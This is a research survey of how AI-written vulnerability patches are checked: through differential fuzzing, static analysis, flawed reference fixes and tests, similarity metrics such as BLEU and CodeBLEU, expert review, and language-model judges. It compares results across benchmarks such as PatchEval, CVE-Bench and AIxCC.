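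### Comparing with the vulnerable program

A maintainer fixing a new bug has no reference fix, but can compare how the patched and vulnerable programs behave on inputs that don't trigger the flaw.

Wang and Meng, in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, apply this idea to websites written in PHP. Many of the applications they examined had no usable tests. Their system, SlicePatch, replays the exploit and then runs two copies of the site, one vulnerable and one patched. A fuzzer builds requests from the exploit and from values in the changed code, and sends each request to both copies for an hour. A patch fails if any of these things happens:

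- A variant of the attack works on the patched site.
- PHP reports a syntax error or a fatal error that the patch introduced.
- A harmless request gets a different page or status code from the two copies, after SlicePatch has removed timestamps and other values that always change.

SlicePatch returns the evidence to the model, which tries again. With GPT-5, it fixed 91 of 96 vulnerabilities in 12 applications, compared with 80 without the fuzzing. The vulnerabilities were of only three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection.

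Across seven models, 35.7% of the failed patches had blocked the original exploit and failed only during fuzzing. This is a share of all failed patches, including those that the exploit replay had already rejected, although Wang and Meng describe it as a share of the "seemingly correct" ones. By their counts, 143 of GPT-5's patches passed the replay and 52 of those failed the fuzzing, which gives the replay a false discovery rate of 36%. Of those 52 patches, 25 were still open to a variant of the attack, 26 caused PHP errors, and only one changed the response to a harmless request.

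The fuzzing rejected two correct patches because the test requests had changed database settings on one copy of the site but not the other. In Piwigo, a photo gallery, it also accepted a patch with a syntax error that broke the login. The fuzzer spent the whole hour trying to log in, found no successful attack and recorded a pass. Wang and Meng later corrected this fault.

Sarker and Lahiri tested the same approach on C and C++ programs. They used 134 correct patches and 251 incorrect ones, which they made by introducing small errors into the maintainers' fixes. All of them stopped the original crash. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and looking only for new crashes or failed builds exposed 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing each program's behaviour with that of the vulnerable version raised this to 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. AI agents may make different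 mistakes from these artificial ones, so the detection rate for AI-generated patches may differ.

By the researchers' own review, the technical limits of the analysis explained only 29% of the false alarms. False alarms also arise because maintainers sometimes change harmless behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC bug, the old code continued after one kind of error without crashing. The maintainers' fix made it stop and report the error, and the comparison flagged that change. Sarker and Lahiri therefore treat a difference as a reason for a developer to investigate, and they supply the input that caused it.

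The method also misses some errors. For example, the AI patch for `range()` misbehaves only on calls that crashed the old version of PHP, so the old version gives no valid result for comparison.

### Fixes that introduce new vulnerabilities

A patch can also fix one problem and create a new security flaw, which the existing tests and a sanitizer may both miss.

In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such flaws in patches for SWE-bench issues, which are mostly ordinary bugs and feature requests. They ran three static analysers, which scan source code for dangerous patterns, on the changed files before and after each patch. They kept a new warning only if at least two of the tools had raised new warnings in the same file. One author then checked the remaining warnings by hand.

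| Source of the patches | Issues | Confirmed new vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Maintainers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| Maintainers, same 2,294 issues | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

Llama 3.3 introduced 11 times as many vulnerabilities as the maintainers did, though in only 0.6% of the issues. GPT-5.4 nano, a much newer model, introduced about as many as the maintainers, but the numbers are too small for a firm comparison. The OpenHands total is misleading because 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities came from three issues. Its patch for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long.

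The true number could be higher, because requiring two tools to flag a file will have hidden some real flaws. It could also be lower, because the reviewer assumed that an attacker could control the input to any function, which isn't always true. The study also seems to count patches that didn't solve the issue, many of which a maintainer would probably have rejected. It wasn't designed around security patches, so it can't give a rate for them.

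A reasonable request to fix a bug can lead to insecure code. In Django, a framework for building websites, a bug put a sorting instruction in the wrong part of a database query. The maintainers fixed it by removing the instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and assembled the query by hand, pasting field names straight into it. Anyone able to control a field name could then add their own database commands.

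Another issue was a request for stronger password hashing, which scrambles stored passwords so that a thief can't easily read them. The project already used Argon2, an algorithm designed to make guessing slow. Llama 3.3's patch would have made stolen passwords easier to crack, because it added a scheme based on SHA-256, which lacks Argon2's protection, and a password check that used the even weaker MD5.

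## Errors in the reference fixes and tests

Most of the checks described so far rely on the maintainers' own fix. But maintainers also get security fixes wrong, and a benchmark built on a wrong fix misgrades AI patches. The tests can have errors even when the fix is correct.

### How often human fixes fail

Few studies of AI patches include a human error rate for comparison. The usual estimate comes from Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, who collected fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and looked for flaws that maintainers had to fix more than once:

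1. They searched each project's history for other changes that mentioned the same CVE number or the original fix. Together with the changes already on record, this gave more than one change for 22.0% of the vulnerabilities.
2. They set aside the cases where maintainers made all the changes within 24 hours, since these were probably one fix in several pieces. That left 14.2% of the vulnerabilities.
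3. They examined a random sample of 50 of the remaining cases. In 26 the first fix was incomplete, and in 17 it introduced a new error. Four cases had both faults.
4. They scaled up. 52% of 14.2% is about 7% incomplete, and 34% of 14.2% is about 5% with a new error.

Li and colleagues cite a figure of 12% for defective patches, which is the sum of these two figures and so counts patches with both faults twice. Of the 50 cases, 39 had at least one fault, which gives a combined estimate of about 11%. The new errors include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

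The true rate is probably higher, because Li and Paxson could count a faulty fix only if somebody noticed the fault and linked the later change to the original. For half of the incomplete fixes in the sample, the later change came more than 181 days after the original.

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) studied 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches. The US National Vulnerability Database lists more than one patch for 1,646 of them. Three researchers classified these by hand and found 641 with an incomplete fix and 119 with a fix that introduced a bug, or 2.6% and 0.5% of the whole set. These low percentages don't show that maintainers have improved, because the study used only the patches in the database, and Li and Paxson had found that searching project histories nearly doubled the number of vulnerabilities with several changes.

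One of the incomplete fixes was for XFS, a Linux file system. The maintainers added a check that a count read from the disk was not above a maximum, but the kernel stored the count in a variable that could hold negative numbers. A very large count became negative and passed the check. The maintainers corrected the variable's type 18 days later.

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes of incomplete fixes: the developer was misled by the crash, overlooked similar modules, or introduced a new logic error. AI agents make the same mistakes.

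### Attackers and incomplete fixes

Project Zero, a security research team at Google, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Many are closely related to flaws already reported. The counts below are from Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), Stone (2022) and Google (2023).

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Closely related to an earlier flaw |
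|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 |

These are shares of exploited flaws, so they can't be compared with Li and Paxson's 7%, which is a share of fixes. A good patch that nobody got around doesn't appear in the table. A related flaw also doesn't always point to a bad patch. One of the six from 2020 was in Apple's copy of some old font code, while the earlier report concerned Microsoft's copy.

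Stone calls a patch complete only if it stops all exploitation of the flaw and covers every place that needs the fix. Vendors often block only the route that the PoC takes, and sometimes they fail to block even that. After Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer in 2019, the original PoC still worked, so rerunning it once would have exposed the failure. Google needed a second patch for a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that patch introduced another vulnerability.

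The font library FreeType had an overflow much like the one in the invented image viewer. In 2014 the maintainers added a check to reject any image more than 32,767 pixels wide or high, but they applied it to copies of the width and height that had been cut to 16 bits. An image 65,537 pixels wide passed because its width was cut to 1. FreeType then reserved memory for a width of 1 but copied in the image at its full width. Attackers were exploiting this in 2020. Checking the original numbers would have prevented both flaws.

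Li and Paxson's 7% for human fixes and the 32% of Codex patches that the Kumushi study found inadequate come from different checks. The Codex patches went through long fuzzing runs and expert review, while a human fix counted as good unless somebody later found a fault in it. A fair comparison would put both through the same checks.

### Grading against an incomplete fix

*P2Patch* comes closer to such a comparison. Besides the hidden exploits described earlier, its benchmark, VulnRepairBench, has a second set that still works after the official fix. Maintainers have since closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. Claude Code had not seen the official fixes, but its single-pass patches blocked 42.1% of the attacks that those fixes let through, and the full cycle of attack and repair raised this to 62.5%.

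A benchmark that treats the official fix as the right answer gives no credit to an AI patch for closing a gap the official fix left, and may penalise it. An AI patch for plexus-utils that also protected neighbouring folders would behave differently from the first official fix, so an output comparison could reject it. A patch with the same gap as the official fix would pass.

Shen and colleagues guard against this in PATCHBENCH with their handwritten reference fixes, but most benchmarks don't go that far.

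Researchers who rely on advisories can mistake a vulnerable version for a fixed one. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerable JavaScript packages, reports 94 advisories for which the PoC still worked on the version listed as fixed. Some of these advisories may name the wrong version, so *X.js* also tested the latest release of each package. Two packages were still vulnerable, although every advisory for them listed the latest release as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000.

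A fix can also consist of several changes, and a benchmark may include only one of them. Three functions in the Linux kernel leaked memory in the same way, and the maintainers corrected each in a separate change. If a benchmark used the first change as its reference fix and had a PoC only for the function it corrected, the fix would look complete. Qi, Li and Wang also found 127 records that included the change that introduced the vulnerability. For Vul4Py, Bui and colleagues kept only advisories that led to exactly one fix. This avoids mix-ups between listed changes, but the one fix can still be incomplete.

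Benchmark designers prefer recent vulnerabilities because models are less likely to have seen the fixes in training. But people have also had less time to find faults in those fixes. If an incomplete fix is typically followed by a second one half a year later, a benchmark built from last month's fixes will contain some that nobody yet knows are incomplete.

### PatchEval

Maintainers often combine a security fix with unrelated changes, such as tidying the code or adding a feature. If a benchmark treats the whole change as the reference fix, it may penalize an AI patch for leaving out the unrelated parts.

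In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) separated these changes by hand for 1,000 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. Four security researchers cut each fix down to the lines needed to remove the flaw. Eight senior experts then reviewed the results and revised 103 of them, about one in ten, because the researchers had separated the edits incorrectly or the fix itself was unsuitable.

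Only 230 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities have an environment in which a patch can run, because the researchers could not get a working exploit test for the rest. They found public tests for 442 vulnerabilities and allowed two hours to get each working, which succeeded for 192. For the other 558, they tried to write a test from scratch under the same limit and succeeded for 38.

Wei and colleagues tested ten models on their own and three agents. A patch had to pass the exploit test and the unit tests. The best result was 53 of 230 tasks (23.0%), from SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the prompt included the vulnerable function. When agents had to find the function themselves, the best result was 43, from OpenHands with the same model. Counting every task that at least one model or agent solved, the total was 98.

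Of the 61 SWE-agent patches that stopped the exploit, 8 failed the unit tests, a false discovery rate of 13%. This is close to the rate in Vul4Py, which also took most of its exploit tests from the maintainers.

### Tests that accept only one fix

In July 2026 the PatchEval team released PatchEval-Verified, with revised tests for the same 230 vulnerabilities. According to its README, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), the team had adapted some of the original exploit tests from the vulnerable projects' regression tests. Those tests depended too closely on how the maintainers had fixed the flaw, so they could reject a patch that removed it in another way.

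The original team had checked every exploit test by confirming that it failed before the official fix and passed afterwards. This standard check can't detect this problem. Suppose the maintainers fix a flaw by adding a function called `is_safe_path`, and their test calls that function directly. The test fails on the vulnerable version, where the function doesn't exist, and passes on the fixed version. But it also fails on any other correct fix that doesn't happen to use the same name.

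A similar problem may explain why some PatchEval tests did not compile with the vulnerable code. *ExploreRepair* (2026), which describes another repair system, had to drop seven vulnerabilities for this reason. In Go, a test that calls a function added by the official fix would not compile with the vulnerable code. *ExploreRepair* also found that only 176 of the 230 vulnerabilities have unit tests as well as an exploit test. For the other 54, the benchmark has no separate check on whether a patch breaks the program.

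Scores on PatchEval-Verified are much higher than the original ones.

| Agent | Model | Solved | Share of 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 | 83.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 187 | 81.3% |
| Codex | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 185 | 80.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 181 | 78.7% |
| Trae | Seed 2.1 Turbo | 166 | 72.2% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 2.7 Code | 157 | 68.3% |
| OpenCode | GLM 5.2 | 154 | 67.0% |
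| Codex | MiniMax M3 | 152 | 66.1% |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 144 | 62.6% |

The rise from 53 to 193 doesn't show how much the new tests mattered, because the two sets of results have no models in common and use different agents. The choice of agent alone can make a large difference. *EviRepair* (2026) ran three agents with the same three models, and their average scores on PatchEval were 70.0% for Codex, 71.9% for OpenCode and 79.1% for EviRepair's own system. Measuring the effect of the new tests would require grading one set of patches with both the old and new tests.

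In the original experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 52 vulnerabilities in one attempt, but 122 when it could see the test results and revise its patch over five rounds. Much of that gain probably came from correcting compilation errors and real mistakes. But if a test demanded a particular function or error message, the test results would also have shown the model what to write.

The new tests are stricter in that they also look for weaknesses the old ones missed. According to the README, the original official fix may not pass them. Allowing this is reasonable because official fixes are often incomplete, but it removes a safeguard, since an official fix that passes shows that the test can be passed. If the official fix fails, researchers need another fix that passes to tell a demanding test from a broken one.

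*Decided or Open?* (2026), a study of general program repair, proposes a way to find broken tests from published results, without running anything. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix word for word. These copies should always pass, so the share that a benchmark records as failures shows how often it rejects correct patches. The method can reveal a faulty set-up or a test that gives inconsistent results, but not the problem in PatchEval, because an exact copy of the official fix will pass a test designed around that fix.

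AI systems can now build benchmark tasks, but their tests need checking too. *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes a system that rebuilt 215 PatchEval tasks, and evaluators rated 74% of its tests as equal to or better than the experts' versions. On another 454 vulnerabilities from May to December 2025, only 66.2% of the system's reproductions passed a strict manual review.

### CVE-Bench and its five faulty tests

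Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro, whose experiment appeared earlier under the username giovannigatti, found both kinds of error when building CVE-Bench in May 2026. It covers 20 recent vulnerabilities in 18 Python projects. Some of the maintainers' fixes were visibly insufficient, and others removed the reported flaw but introduced a new one. Claude Sonnet wrote each security test from the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix. Gatti Pinheiro then checked that the test failed before the fix and passed afterwards.

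Each model tried to fix every vulnerability from each of three descriptions. The first was the full security advisory. The second described what an attacker could do but not where the flaw was. The third named the file and function but only hinted at what was wrong. The agent had 20 turns to search the code, edit it and run the visible tests. The harness then ran the hidden security test and the project's regression suite.

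| Model | Full advisory | Attack only | Location only | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 11 | 8 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 |

Poolside makes the two Laguna models. Gatti Pinheiro left out Anthropic's models because they cost too much to run. Some of the failures were missing patches rather than bad ones, because GPT-5.5 and Laguna M.1 each stopped without editing anything in 16 to 20 of their 60 runs.

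After Gatti Pinheiro corrected the five faulty tests mentioned earlier, each model's success rate rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, which is only two to four extra successes in 60 runs. The ranking did not change. However, some of the differences between the OpenAI and Poolside models were not statistically significant before the correction, and four of them were afterwards, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.040.

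Even those p-values are probably too favourable. The calculation treats each model's 60 runs as separate tasks, but they cover only 20 vulnerabilities, three times each. A model that can fix a flaw from one description is more likely to fix it from another.

Four of the vulnerabilities were never solved by any model. Gatti Pinheiro says that these are not benchmark defects, because no model produced a correct fix that the tests rejected. That may well be right, but failure by every model is still a good reason to recheck the tests, particularly since five tests in the benchmark have already needed correction.

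Other benchmarks are also called *CVE-Bench*, so readers need the authors' names to know which one a score refers to. The one by Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025) is much larger, with 509 vulnerabilities from 120 projects in four programming languages.

### Vulnerabilities that may not exist

A benchmark can also be wrong about whether code needs fixing. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests whether AI agents can find, patch and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. It has 120 vulnerabilities from 40 security audits.

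OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the dataset two weeks later. It concluded that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited:

- One supposedly let an attacker withdraw the same funds repeatedly before the contract updated its records. In fact, each withdrawal still reduces the attacker's balance, and the contract cancels the whole transaction if the balance would fall below zero.
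- One relied on a subtraction wrapping around to a huge number. Since version 0.8, the Solidity language has stopped the transaction when this happens, and the contract uses a later version.
- One involved reusing a signed payment on a different network. The signature already includes the network, so it would not be valid there.
- One involved cancelling an order twice to get two refunds. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without one.

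An agent asked to repair one of these should leave the code alone, but a benchmark would score that as a failure and might pass an agent that added a pointless check.

Four out of 120 is about 3%, but OpenZeppelin did not review the whole dataset, so the true share could be higher. The company also sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, which gives it an interest in the result. However, its objections are specific enough for anyone who knows Solidity to check against the code. OpenZeppelin recommends that every vulnerability in a benchmark come with a working PoC. For the wrapping subtraction, running the PoC on the real contract should have exposed the error.

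### The main benchmarks compared

The scores in the table below come from different tasks, agents and budgets, so they don't show which benchmarks are harder. Several are for models that their developers have since replaced. Vals AI's CyberBench includes newer models, such as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but its scores don't measure patching alone.

| Benchmark | Year | Languages | Cases | Source of ground truth | Checks applied | Latest leading score |
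|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul4J | 2022 | Java | 79 | Exploit tests, some from the projects | Exploit test, test suite | 24.8% of patches (a Gemini Flash model, 64 cases) |
| SEC-bench | 2025 | C, C++ | 200, later 300 | PoCs and fixes prepared by AI agents, original 200 checked by hand | PoC replay | 97.3% (Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| AutoPatchBench | 2025 | C, C++ | 136 | Crashes from fuzzing, reference fixes | PoC replay, fuzzing, comparison of internal values | About 11% (2025 models, 113 easier cases) |
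| VulnRepairEval | 2025 | Python | 23 | Published exploits | Exploit replay | 26.1% (SWE-agent, DeepSeek V3) |
| PatchEval | 2025 | Go, JavaScript, Python | 230 | Maintainers' fixes, separated by hand; mostly public exploit tests | Exploit test, unit tests where available | 23.0% (SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt) |
| PatchEval-Verified | 2026 | Go, JavaScript, Python | 230 | Tests revised by the researchers | Revised tests | 83.9% (Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol) |
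| PVBench | 2026 | C, C++ | 209 | Maintainers' tests | PoC replay, regression suite, developer tests | 50.1% (PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4) |
| CVE-Bench (Gatti Pinheiro) | 2026 | Python | 20 | Tests written by Claude Sonnet from the maintainers' fixes | Hidden security test, regression suite | 50% (GPT-5.5) |
| Vul4Py | 2026 | Python | 100 | Maintainers' tests | Exploit test, functional tests | 43% (OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4) |
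| PATCHBENCH | 2026 | C, C++ | 213 | Reference fixes written by hand | Exploit variants, harmless inputs, output comparison, unit tests | 59.2% (Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| VulnRepairBench | 2026 | C, C++, Java | 101 | Hidden exploits, tested against the official fixes | Exploit replay | 84.7% of exploits blocked (P2Patch, Claude Haiku 4.5) |

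## Grading by similarity, by experts and by language models

Many vulnerabilities, including most of those in PatchEval, have no working exploit test. Without one, researchers can measure how closely a patch resembles the reference fix, or ask an expert or a language model to judge the patch. Experts also review patches that have passed every test, because some of these are still wrong.

### Similarity to the reference fix

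The strictest similarity measure is exact match, which counts a patch as correct only if the repaired code is identical to the reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, gives partial credit. It splits the code into tokens (names, numbers, operators and brackets) and looks for runs of one to four tokens that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For example, p₂ is the share of the patch's two-token sequences that also appear in the reference. BP is a penalty for code shorter than the reference.

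CodeBLEU adds three more comparisons. *Evaluating Pre-trained Language Models for Repairing API Misuses* (2023) gives the formula:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

The weighted version of BLEU gives extra credit for keywords such as `return`. The syntax match compares the structure of the two pieces of code, and the data-flow match compares how values pass between variables. The four weights are often 0.25 each.

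An invented example shows how these scores can mislead. A program stores a value at position `i` of an array with 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. The index `i` cannot be negative, but the program never checks whether it is above 15.

```c
/* Reference fix */
if (i >= 16) return ERROR;
buf[i] = value;
return OK;

/* Patch A */
if (i > 16) return ERROR;
buf[i] = value;
return OK;

/* Patch B */
if (i < 16) {
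    buf[i] = value;
    return OK;
}
return ERROR;
```

| Patch | Exact match | BLEU | What happens when `i` is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.85 | Writes past the end of the array |
| B | No | 0.59 | Returns an error |

Patch A differs from the reference by one character and leaves the flaw open, yet it scores higher than patch B, which closes the flaw. CodeBLEU would not help much, because patch A has the same structure and data flow as the reference.

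Exact match correctly rejects patch A, but it also rejects patch B. It almost never accepts a bad patch unless the reference itself is bad, so nearly all its errors are rejections of good patches.

A plain copy of the buggy code can also get high BLEU and CodeBLEU scores without a single exact match, as *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023) points out. If the maintainers fixed a 100-line function by changing one line, the vulnerable version already matches the fixed one on the other 99 lines.

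*CodeBLEU* (2020) made the original case for the metric by showing that it correlated better than BLEU with human ratings of code on all three tasks tested. But the raters were not checking whether an exploit still worked. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024), a study that used GPT-4o, replayed exploits against 111 patches and found almost no correlation between a patch's CodeBLEU score and whether it stopped the crash (−0.008, p = 0.94). Replay is a lenient check, so this doesn't rule out some link between CodeBLEU and full correctness, but a score that doesn't predict whether a patch passes replay is not much use for grading.

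*NoFunEval* (2024) does provide some evidence for grading by similarity. It reports an average correlation of 0.72 between DiffBLEU, a related score, and security scores from CodeQL, a tool that scans code for dangerous patterns. But the correlation is across models, and a better model may write code that is both safer and closer to what the maintainers wrote. Similarity could then rank models fairly well and still be useless for deciding whether to accept a particular patch.

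### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored patches

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours in August 2025. Many of the paper's authors belong to Team Atlanta, which won.

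The final had 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that the AI models could not have seen the fixes in training.

The contest scored patches by running them. DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Apply the patch and build the program.
2. Run all the available functional tests.
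3. After the deadline, replay the exploits that the organisers and all the teams found for the vulnerability.
4. Review the results, which may include checks by people.

Step 3 makes this stricter than replaying a single PoC against each patch, as the semifinal did. The rules also banned some tricks that tests might miss, such as deleting every call that frees memory to stop a program from freeing the same memory twice.

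A successful patch earned six points if the team submitted it at once and three at the deadline, while an exploit earned at most two. To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each team's points on a challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. The penalty was mild, since a team with half its submissions wrong still kept 94% of its points.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams patched 43 of 70 known vulnerabilities, in 45 minutes on average. The count of 70 is broader than the 63 planted flaws, so the 43 patches aren't comparable with the results below.

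### Expert review of the patches

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler repair tools, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on the same 63 vulnerabilities. MultiRetrieval is a basic agent that searches the code and writes a patch. Both tools used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two experts then checked the patches that had compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the functional tests.

Many of the accepted patches were wrong. One for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours. Another, for a Java library that unpacks archives, rewrote relative links as absolute ones when it only needed to check that they stayed inside the destination folder.

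Team Atlanta repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer agents. The ten configurations described earlier, which combined four agent frameworks with five models, produced 630 patches. Team members reviewed them all by hand, and a second reviewer cross-checked 456. They counted a patch as wrong if it suppressed the crash but introduced a new bug or unexpectedly changed what the program does.

| Agent | Runs | Vulnerabilities with an accepted patch | Correct on review | Accepted but wrong |
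|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval, 2025 | 3 | 57 | 31 | 46% |
| Claude Code, 2025 | 3 | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| Weakest configuration, 2026 | 1 | About 60 | About 36 | About 40% |
| Best configuration, 2026 | 1 | About 56 | About 45 | About 20% |

Team Atlanta's use of the 2025 Claude Code result as a direct baseline is slightly unfair to the 2026 agents, because the 2025 figures combine three runs and the 2026 figures come from a single run.

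The number of correct fixes rose from 33 in 2025 to about 45 with the best 2026 configuration, but the number of vulnerabilities with a patch that passed the automatic checks rose only from 53 to about 56. Nearly all of the improvement came from correct patches replacing incorrect ones that had also passed.

The weakest 2026 configuration was no more reliable than the 2025 baseline, though. About 40% of its accepted patches were wrong.

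The 145 wrong patches were spread over only 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, so different agents tended to fail on the same ones. Besides the altered behaviour, treated symptoms and weak checks described earlier, the reviewers recorded three smaller groups:

- In 15 cases, the patch used the wrong function or data type. In a task based on Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, many agents kept relying on a packet's own statement of its length, which an attacker can set to anything.
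- In another 15, the patch took the wrong approach to the attack. For a variant of a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j2, many agents allowed a list of approved protocols for remote lookups, when the right fix was to switch those lookups off.
- In 4 cases, the reviewers could not agree.

The model mattered more than the framework. The clearest jump was from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Frameworks usually differed by a few patches, which could easily be chance in a single run.

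Zhang and colleagues say that the more accurate contest systems reduced wrong answers to 16–21%. That figure appears to be based on the contest's accuracy rates, which also count duplicate patches as errors, so it is not really comparable with the 20–40% from Team Atlanta's review.

This kind of review takes a lot of work. In the 2025 experiment, Claude Code's model calls cost $119.53, and checking its patches took a person a week. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once because of the manual work, so nobody knows how much its results would vary from run to run.

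### How far reviewers agree

Expert review is only a good standard if experts agree with one another. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google. Three of them graded 52 patches for five bugs that sanitizers had reported. Every patch had already passed the test that reproduced the bug.

They measured agreement with kappa, which allows for the fact that raters sometimes agree by luck:

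κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each reject 80% of patches. If they decided at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Each rater read the bug report and the reference fix, then wrote their own requirements for a valid fix before grading the patches. Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa of 0.31. They disagreed about the root cause and about whether to accept unnecessary changes, and they sometimes misread the code. Individual raters' verdicts also changed with the requirements they used. When they graded the patches again using a colleague's list, kappa between their first and second verdicts was 0.35 to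 0.49.

The three then agreed on a template for written rubrics, covering the root cause, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Three new raters graded the same patches with the resulting rubrics and reached a kappa of 0.66.

That agreement is better but still far from unanimous. In a larger set of 115 patches, three raters using a shared rubric disagreed on 34 (30%). In 15 of those cases, a rater had overlooked a requirement.

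Given this, Team Atlanta's four disputed cases seem surprisingly few. The reviewers may have settled most disagreements by discussion, but Team Atlanta doesn't report how often they initially disagreed. It also gives only a short general definition of a wrong patch and no written requirements for each bug. Other manual studies have similar gaps, though nobody seems to have counted how many do.

The missing criteria can change a headline result. Bui and colleagues accepted only patches equivalent to the maintainers' fix. By that rule, 74% of the patches in PVBench's manual check were correct. Counting patches that work but are slower or harder to maintain raises the figure to 90%. The gap between RootSink's two raters may also have come from different standards.

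### Language models as judges

A language model can read a patch in seconds and costs far less than a security expert. Wei and colleagues tested language models as graders with PatchEval. They gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 the vulnerability's details, the reference fix and a candidate patch, and asked for a verdict of success or failure. They then compared the verdicts with the results of the exploit and unit tests.

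The judges matched the tests 76–81% of the time. So many of the patches had failed that always answering "failure" would have matched the tests about as often.

| Model that wrote the patches | Agreement if the answer is always "failure" | GPT-4.1 as judge | Gemini 2.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.3% | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.4% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 80.4% | 79.5% |

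A rough estimate from the published totals is that about half of the patches the judges accepted had failed the tests, and that the judges rejected more than half of the patches that had passed. These rates correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, so the verdicts carried some information, but not enough to rely on.

The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-4.1 accepted 160 of its own patches for the full set of 1,000 vulnerabilities, while Gemini 2.5 accepted 254 of them.

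One cause is that a judge doesn't run the code. A patch for a flaw in Grafana, a program that displays data as charts, didn't compile because it called functions from a library that the file no longer imported. The judge still praised it for preventing an injection attack. Judges also rejected good patches for looking different from the reference fix, an error that similarity scoring produces too.

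Faulty tests may explain some of the disagreement. The PatchEval team later found that some of its original tests rejected good fixes (see the previous section), so a judge that accepted one of those fixes would have been right. Nobody has published a regrade of the same verdicts against the new tests.

The paper describes model judges as unreliable in its introduction, but its appendix describes them as a practical substitute where an approximate answer is enough. The comparison with always answering "failure" favours the introduction's view.

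A language model judge does better with a good rubric. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each bug, which two developers checked and corrected. Gemini then used the rubrics to grade the 115 patches, and the researchers compared its grades with the raters' final consensus.

| What the judge had to work from | Kappa, all 115 patches | Kappa, 81 patches on which the raters were unanimous |
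|---|---|---|
| Reference fix only | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Rubric as drafted by the model | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Rubric corrected by developers | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Most of the difference came from the human corrections. Developers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, usually to delete requirements that a good fix didn't need to meet. Ten drafts required a fix to match the reference fix too closely.

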